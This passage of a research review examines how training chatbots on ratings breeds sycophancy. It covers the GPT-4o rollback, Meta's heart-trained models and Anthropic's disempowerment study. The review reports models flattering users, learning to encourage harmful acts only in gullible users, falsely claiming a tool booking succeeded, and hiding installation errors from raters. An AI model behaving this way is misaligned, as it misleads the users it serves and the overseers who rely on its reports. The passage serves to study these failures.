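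Experiments on politics found a similar preference. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint, reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots based on four models. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views and too much confidence. These chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Asking raters to judge fairness or balance may therefore do little to correct a preference for agreement, because the rater's own view affects what looks balanced.

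### Accuracy under pressure and approval

A chatbot can also be honest without being instructed to oppose the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly agreeable, and another to be strongly agreeable. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful.

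In the first test, each version answered factual questions while a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version was still correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the default and 9 percent for the strongly agreeable version. All four versions scored between 53 and 54 percent on a separate test in which nobody argued, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure and not how much it knew.

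In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction, with an average satisfaction score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the default. They also trusted it less than the default. The default and the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, so making an already agreeable model more agreeable brought no detectable gain in approval.

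In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a store that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbor. Each participant wrote a draft, got feedback from one version of the model and revised it without letting the model rewrite it. A different language model then graded both drafts from 0 to 5, using the scoring guide from an English exam. The table shows what the researchers measured in the discussions and the emails, apart from participants' ratings.

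| Version | Discussions after which confidence fell | Average gain in email score | Words added to email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 13.9% | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Default | 3.6% | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Mildly agreeable | 7.0% | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Strongly agreeable | 9.7% | 0.24 | 8.8 |

People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. On average, they became more confident in their opinions, again with no significant difference between versions. But people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose some confidence than those who talked to the default, although this result was borderline after correction for the number of tests. This loss is hard to classify as a benefit or a harm, because someone who has just heard a good argument against a four-day week, for example, perhaps ought to be less sure about it.

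The final emails did not differ detectably in quality. The study could have missed a small difference, because the margin of error was about 0.15 points and the emails improved by only 0.3 points on average. Short emails may also have been too easy to write for honest criticism to help much.

Naveed and Fain caution that the "accuracy-approval gap" in their title does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy debates where no answer was correct. They also can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its wording. The effect of a friendly tone in Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that wording explains part of the dislike. If so, developers could recover some of the lost approval without making the model less accurate.

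### Trials that lasted weeks

All the effects described so far appeared within a single session. A few randomized trials followed people for longer and found fewer clear effects.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) studied 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group had a casual conversation with it. Two to three weeks later, 75 percent of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. A developer who measured success by whether people followed the advice would have counted most of these conversations as helpful.

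In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They used steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait by a chosen amount. The trials had 3,532 participants, some of whom used the chatbots for four weeks. People found relationship-seeking chatbots appealing at first, especially the moderately relationship-seeking ones. Over the month, the appeal declined, while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship grew. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

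This gap between liking a chatbot and wanting to return to it is a problem for developers who use either as a proxy for welfare. A first-day rating would have overstated how much people enjoyed the chatbot later, while their intention to return would have suggested that it was becoming more valuable to them. However, the evidence that people become dependent on chatbots is still weak. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but did not show true psychological attachment or behavioral addiction.

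*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the trial didn't randomize amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

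None of these three trials directly tested agreement, but a more recent one did. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week study with a representative sample of the US population. The agreeable chatbot immediately provided emotional support and made people feel good about themselves, but over time its users found that dealing with other people took more effort and was less satisfying. A rating at the end of each conversation would have captured the support but not the later change.

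### Is it paternalistic to overrule a rating?

A developer that trains a chatbot to challenge people who prefer agreement is putting its own judgement above theirs. Adults know their own relationships better than a company does, and they are entitled to want comfort after a bad day. Lee grants that a chatbot can be accurate but cruel if it opens with a rebuttal. The objection is especially strong against the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who counted less willingness to apologize as a harm without knowing who was at fault.

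A partial answer to this objection is that people who rate a comforting reply highly are judging only that reply. They have not asked for a model trained to comfort everyone, and may not want one. Developers also can't stay neutral, because they have to choose a default, and if they base it on pooled ratings, they overrule users who prefer bluntness. Lee suggests letting users set how much a chatbot challenges them, which would answer much of the objection but would not help people who don't know that the default leans towards agreement.

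A developer can also overrule a rating without imposing its own idea of a good life, by deferring to what the same user thinks at another time. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to contact a friend first after a quarrel. The chatbot replies that the user's feelings are valid and they owe nobody a call, and the user rates the reply highly. If the user later misses the friend and wishes they had called, the advice was bad by their own standard. The standard could also be a goal they stated before the conversation, such as keeping the friendship or hearing the other side. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI.

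Both versions of this standard have weaknesses. People's stated goals can be a poor guide to what they want in a particular case. In the PRISM dataset, participants' stated priorities did little to predict which features of an answer they would reward. Regret depends on what people find out, and the user may never learn that the friend was waiting for a call, so a lack of regret does not prove that the advice was good. *Constructive Alignment* warns that the chatbot may also change the standard itself. For example, after months of easy agreement from a chatbot, someone might sincerely decide that friends who argue are not worth the trouble.

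Still, researchers can collect later judgements, which draw on more information than a rating given at the end of a chat. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* describes a trial in which 258 people answered questions about a relationship problem before and after they discussed it with a chatbot or did a writing exercise. Two weeks later, 240 of them answered the same questions again.

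Few of the findings on agreement meet this standard. Treating a lower willingness to apologize as a harm depends on the researchers' idea of a good outcome, though Reddit users' verdicts supported that idea in the imagined disputes. The same is true of treating more extreme political views as a harm, since some people would be glad to hold their opinions more strongly. Overconfidence is different, because hardly anyone wants to be surer than the evidence justifies. The researchers graded the emails with an exam's scoring guide, and participants had not chosen the task.

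Hall and Hart's participants judged their own learning, but they did so immediately, and some may have wanted sympathy more than a lesson. Luettgau and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues come closer to the standard because they used people's later reports of how they were doing. Those reports showed no lasting benefit, which is not evidence of harm. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best evidence that agreement can damage something users care about, because its participants reported being less satisfied with other people. However, someone can be less satisfied with their friends without regretting the chatbot's advice or blaming the chatbot for the change.

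## Training on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Users may take weeks to regret bad advice, but they also give immediate ratings that cost developers nothing to collect. ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users can attach a heart to a message from Meta's chatbot. Developers have good reason to want these ratings in training, because they come from people with real needs. But they are harder to interpret than annotators' ratings, because users choose whether to rate and nobody tells them what to reward.

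### Who presses the button

Annotators rate every answer in their queue, but most users seldom rate anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that about 0.1 percent of messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. Ratings therefore depend on what prompts people to press a button as well as on how satisfied they are.

Suppose a chatbot can give a brisk reply or a warm one, and either would satisfy 80 percent of users. In both cases, 4 percent of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Among satisfied users, 1 percent press thumbs-up after the brisk reply and 4 percent after the warm one, because warmth makes people want to respond in kind. If 1,000 users see each reply, the brisk one gets 8 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, while the warm one gets 32 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down. The brisk reply's ratings are then 50 percent positive and the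 warm reply's are 80 percent positive, although both satisfied the same number of users. A model trained on such ratings would learn to be warm whether or not warmth helped anyone.

Users also tend to rate one answer at a time, whereas annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A thumbs-up may therefore reflect an easy question rather than a good answer, which makes it harder to train a reward model on these ratings. The problem seems fairly small. Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the verdicts for those answers alone. Its accuracy at picking the better of two answers was only about 3 percent lower than that of a model trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

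The lack of a written standard probably matters more. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to reward an answer for correcting a false premise, but a thumbs-up button comes with no instructions, so users may press it because an answer was right or because it was kind. *WildReward* (2026), which built a training set from users' reactions in chat logs, found that people often responded negatively when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. An annotator following guidelines could have given the same refusal the highest rating.

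### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users.

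The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts. It also did well in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. But some of the expert testers who try each new model before launch said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behavior discouraged it. It launched the model despite the testers' impressions because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

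Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more critical account of that decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B tests preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy, apparently before the launch. OpenAI itself says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

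OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

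OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of several changes may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

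Whatever the exact cause, the A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs signal because they relied partly on the same signal. If users like flattery, their ratings will train the model to flatter them, and they will then rate the flattering model highly in the tests. The testers' impressions were vague, but the testers were judging something other than whether users liked the responses.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

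GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5 percent by year's end. Daily use is no better than thumbs ratings as a measure of welfare, since people may also return out of attachment.

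### Training on hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the user signal can't be isolated. Han and colleagues came closer by training three versions of a Llama model for Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts had in training. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. This suggests that hearts track engagement, which may or may not correlate with welfare.

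One reward model was trained to predict whether a chatbot's message would get a heart from the user, using a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a message with a heart. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although most were probably acceptable to the people who read them. The reward model did this narrow task well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

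Each of the three new versions then answered at least a million prompts from real users. All three were also trained with a helpfulness reward, learned from annotators, and a safety reward, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in testing | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
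| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28 percent, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at the highest weight as 16 percent, but a percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The loss was 0.25 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that an annotator would prefer the original model's answer roughly 56 percent of the time. That loss is modest, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that the method maintained helpfulness and safety.

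The model learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they end a conversation on a good note. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, although saying goodbye doesn't make anyone happier with the conversation. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

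Apart from the goodbyes, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The hearts model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. They warn that the hearts model would mainly reward a positive tone if used alone.

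In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later paper from Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave user signals a smaller role in training 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used annotators' preferences as the main reward because user signals remained noisy after extensive filtering. They experimented with five signals, including hearts and thumbs-down, but used only thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. They call it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. The annotators did not judge welfare either, because they ranked replies by how engaging they were.

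### What Claude's users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied whether users give high ratings to conversations that could harm them. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the study used conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot.

The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning how likely a conversation is to lead to one of these outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbors are spying on them, declare a user's partner toxic, or write a message to an ex that the user sends word for word. This potential is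 not the same as harm, and the researchers point out that doctors also have it, because patients depend on them for both information and treatment.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as routine coding, and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a mild case graded as moderate still passes.

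Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Users usually took an active part, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and accepting the answer.

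Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8 percent were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the sample as a whole. The researchers report the same pattern across subject areas, so it is not just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

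They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were again above the baseline. When users appeared to have acted against their own values, or made judgements that were not really theirs, ratings were well below it. Many of these users expressed regret. One wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message Claude had drafted.

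This contrast fits the idea that people rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm. But the contrast partly follows from how the researchers found the cases. They identified false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already praise, and often identified bad actions from expressions of regret, which are already complaints. In the first sample they found no value judgements that had actually been distorted, so the low ratings for that group may rest on few conversations.

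The higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential could also be partly due to timing. Thumbs-up rose from 73 percent of all ratings in December 2024 to 84 percent in July 2025, and these conversations became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations were therefore more likely to come from months when ratings in general were high, but the study compared their ratings with the average for the whole period. This could produce a gap of up to about 4 points even if users were indifferent to disempowerment potential.

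Sharma and colleagues list other limitations. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may mostly rate chats that went unusually well or badly. The researchers applied each rating to the whole conversation, and they can't tell how the same user would have rated a different reply. Their data cover only Claude, and they could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed regret that a user never came back to express. They are also unsure why disempowerment potential became more common. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems, or people who once used ratings to complain about Claude's mistakes may have had less reason to.

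Even with these caveats, nothing in the ratings suggests that users disliked replies with disempowerment potential. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because many users actively hand their judgement over to the chatbot.

### Testing a reward model on the same problem

A developer who trained directly on these ratings might therefore reward disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues tested whether an existing reward model does so. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a user inviting a disempowering reply, for example by asking for confirmation of a suspicion. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary replies to each conversation, and another Claude model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment.

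The researchers used best-of-*N* sampling, described earlier, to see which replies a reward model would select as optimization increased. They tested a standard reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also tested two artificial selectors, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever possible and one that always chose them.

Suppose half of Claude's replies to a prompt support disempowerment. With four replies to choose from, a selector that avoids disempowering replies whenever possible still picks one about 6 percent of the time, when all four are disempowering. A selector that chooses disempowering replies whenever possible picks one about 94 percent of the time. The standard reward model picked disempowering replies at close to the original rate however many replies it chose from, so it did little to discourage or encourage disempowerment.

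This is somewhat reassuring, since the standard model did not show the preference that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seemed to show. But the experiment did not include a reward model trained only on those ratings, so it can't show what such a model would do. The prompts were also artificial. The researchers found that the model judging the replies sometimes gave different verdicts for no apparent reason, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

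### Learning which users to mislead

Averages can also hide a model that behaves well with most people and badly with a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce such a model. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model.

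In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training. In a more realistic version, only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. The researchers gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2 percent and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

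Even a small group of susceptible users is enough for a model to learn to target them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement gains 1 point of reward with them but loses 1 point with anyone else. A model that encourages everyone loses 0.96 points on average (0.02 − 0.98), while a model that encourages only susceptible users gains 0.02 points on average. Training therefore rewards the model for using any clue that separates the two groups.

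A model can target individual users more easily than individual annotators. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user, however, may have shared their life story in the current conversation or an earlier one that the chatbot can draw on, which gives it many more details to use in tailoring its answer to that person.

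Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety data did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful advice, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. But when the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, training with the filter led it to stop falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded and to talk users out of the trip instead. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem, and when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

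The researchers ran these simulations in settings where they expected trouble, and they called one of those settings unrealistic. The simulations show that this kind of training can teach a model to target people, but not that any company's model has learned to do it. Sharma and colleagues did find that disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed vulnerable, but that may be because vulnerable users ask for more guidance. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from something Claude learned in training.

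### What users catch

User feedback may capture things users care about that annotators miss, because annotators follow guidelines that developers wrote. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code can quickly tell whether it works, and OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also exposed a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days of its launch, after it had passed the company's tests. But they did so through written complaints, whereas the thumbs ratings and other measures in the A/B tests had favored the launch.

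Written complaints may be more useful than thumbs because they identify the fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in 2,000 answers. For example, they deleted a condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked language models to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback about the error. The feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 percent for a strong model and from 43 to 78 percent for a small one.

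They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The strong model resolved 89 percent of the complaints when it saw them and 70 percent when it didn't. The small model resolved 53 percent when it saw them and 26 percent when it didn't. These figures are less reliable because the language model that judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). A revision written to answer a complaint could also look responsive without being right.

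The planted errors also revealed a weakness in AI judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the strong model had fixed the error only when given feedback, and asked an AI judge to compare the revisions made with and without it. The judge preferred the corrected answer just 55 percent of the time. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge could therefore miss some faults that users report. The experiment did not compare users with human annotators, who might have caught more.

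Training on such complaints has so far had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in chat logs followed an unsatisfying answer, but training on it improved scores on MT-Bench and not on a harder test. Some complaints are also too personal to generalize. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real complaints and found that only 48 percent should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the chatbot should change that recipe but not the recipes it gives other people.

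*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studied a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. By that rule, the store should not have trusted the shopper's high rating of the advice about televisions. The paper also suggests learning from what people do, since a polite user may thank a chatbot for useless advice but won't buy anything. That signal would still have misled the store at first, because the shopper did buy the television. A later return would have been the useful signal.

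## Ratings when the rater sees only part of what the model did

The shopper rated the store chatbot's reply without seeing the product data behind it. Raters miss even more when a chatbot reads a dozen web pages or runs commands on a computer, then gives them a few sentences about the result to rate. These are cases of partial observability, where the rater sees only some of what the model saw or did.

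*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical theory of what RLHF would teach a model if training worked perfectly and raters judged sensibly but could not see everything the model did.

### What the rater sees and believes

Suppose an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, and *s* is the complete record of what happened. The true return, *G*(*s*), measures how good *s* is by the rater's own standards, including the parts of *s* the rater doesn't know about. The rater sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file, and several records may produce the same log. The rater's belief, *B*(*s*′ | *o*), is the probability they give to each record *s*′ that could have produced *o*.

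The rater judges the log by the average true return of those records, weighted by the belief. Call this the apparent return, *H*:

*H*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) × *G*(*s*′)

The rater's choices between two logs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with *H* as the score. With enough comparisons, RLHF therefore trains the policy to maximize *H*. In the notation used earlier, *G* corresponds to the informed judgement *J* and *H* to the rating *R*, so the theory is about the information gap.

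Lang and colleagues assume that raters average over every possible explanation of a log, which real people don't do. They call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### A silent log

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and can hide error messages by adding a short instruction to a command. In a simplified version, an attempted installation succeeds with probability 0.4. Success is worth 5, failure is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. The log always shows a success, but the agent can keep a failure out of it. If the log shows neither, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

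Trying succeeds 40 percent of the time, and a success is worth 5 and a failure −5, so the expected value of trying is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The agent should leave the computer alone, which is worth 0. But suppose a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it hides a failure. The rater gives the silent log 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. An agent that never tries always leaves a silent log, so its rating is −1. An agent that tries and hides its errors gets 5 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails, for an average of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. RLHF would select the second agent, although its true expected value is −1 and the first agent's is 0.

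A more suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem. If the rater assigns probability *q* to a hidden failure, a silent log gets −5*q*. Not trying then averages −5*q*, and trying with errors hidden averages 2 − 3*q*, which is higher by 2 + 2*q* and so higher for every *q*. Suspicion lowers both ratings, but it lowers the rating for not trying more, because an agent that never tries always leaves a silent log, while an agent that hides errors leaves one only in the 60 percent of cases where it fails.

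| Rater's suspicion (*q*) | Not trying | Trying, errors hidden | Trying, errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| True value | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Making the rater's suspicion accurate doesn't help either. If the rater keeps adjusting *q* to match how the agent currently behaves, *q* rises towards 1 as the agent hides more failures. Not trying then looks worse than ever, with a rating of −5 against −1. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true values would agree if the rater knew exactly which policy had produced each log and reasoned perfectly about it, though they call this case unrealistic. Such a rater would know that silence from an agent that never tries is harmless.

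### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In the theory, a record's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. Each is zero when there is no such gap. A policy's errors are the averages over its records. With *q* at 0.2, a hidden failure worth −5 is rated −1, which is 4 too high. The policy that hides errors produces such a failure 60 percent of the time, so its average overestimation error is 2.4. Not trying is worth 0 but is rated −1, so its underestimation error is 1.

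Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher average rating.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true value.

Neither definition depends on intent. A policy can meet the first one without any plan to deceive if training favored behavior that looked better than it was.

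Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving the rater a more accurate picture sounds good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the advisor is better informed but the student gets no guidance.

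In the installation example, the policy that hides errors shows deceptive inflation whenever *q* is below 1. If *q* is above 0, it also meets the definition of overjustification, because it sometimes replaces a silence that the rater would wrongly find suspicious with a visible success, and takes a risk that isn't worth taking to do so. At *q* = 1 a hidden failure never fools the rater, so only overjustification remains, and hiding errors ties with showing them.

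A clearer case of overjustification arises if people also object to the hiding itself. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −10 and the rater's suspicion is 0.8. Not trying leaves a silent log, which gets −8. Trying with errors hidden gets −2.8, and trying with errors shown gets −1, so RLHF selects trying with errors shown. The agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because doing nothing would look like a cover-up. If the installation had a 60 percent chance of success, an open attempt would be worth making, and the same suspicion would lead to the right policy.

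### At least one failure

By the paper's central theorem, if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best policy. The theorem assumes that the same record always produces the same observation, that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons, and that training has found the policy with the highest apparent return. It also excludes ties, in which the truly best policy looks just as good to raters.

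The proof is short. For any record, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so

overestimation error − underestimation error = *H* − *G*

and the same holds for a policy's averages. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher average *H* than the truly best policy and a lower average *G*. The difference *H* − *G* must therefore be larger for the selected policy. It can be larger only if the overestimation error is higher or the underestimation error is lower. In the first case the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher rating, which is deceptive inflation. In the second it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value, which is overjustification.

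In the example with *q* at 0.2, *H* − *G* is −1 for not trying and 2.4 for hiding errors, an increase of 3.4. Of this, 2.4 comes from more overestimation and 1 from less underestimation.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur, and it doesn't imply that every overrated policy is bad. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best available action looks better than it is, and another in which RLHF selects an action that is better than it looks but still not the best. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO fits the same rater choices.

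A policy can learn to hide problems it did not cause. In another example, some episodes start badly for reasons outside the policy's control, and RLHF can teach the policy to give up later rewards so that the rater can't tell how the episode began. Similarly, the store's chatbot hadn't caused the lack of an 8K television.

Sometimes raters can't avoid these problems, however cleverly they answer, because no pattern of ratings will make the policy choose the best action. Suppose that action C is the best of three, and that it usually produces the same log as action B but occasionally the same log as action A. If raters favor the log that B and C share, the policy will choose B, because B produces that log every time. If they favor the other log, the policy will choose A.

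### If the developer knew what the rater believed

Ordinary RLHF treats ratings as if the rater had seen everything. A developer who knew the rater's belief could instead look for the true returns that would explain the ratings. In the installation example, the developer would know that the silent log's rating of −1 is an average, with a weight of 0.2 on a hidden failure and 0.8 on not trying:

0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.8 × (value of not trying) = −1

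The true values, −5 and 0, fit this equation. But so do 3 and −2, and with those values the best policy is to try and hide errors. More ratings would not help the developer tell which pair is correct, because both predict the same ratings. The developer could rule out the wrong pair by assuming that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, but that assumption doesn't come from the ratings.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undetermined about the true returns. It consists of every change to the returns that some set of rewards for individual steps could produce and that averages to zero, under the rater's belief, for every observation. In linear algebra, this is the intersection of the belief matrix's kernel with the image of the map from rewards to returns. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the true returns up to a constant,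 which doesn't affect which policy is best.

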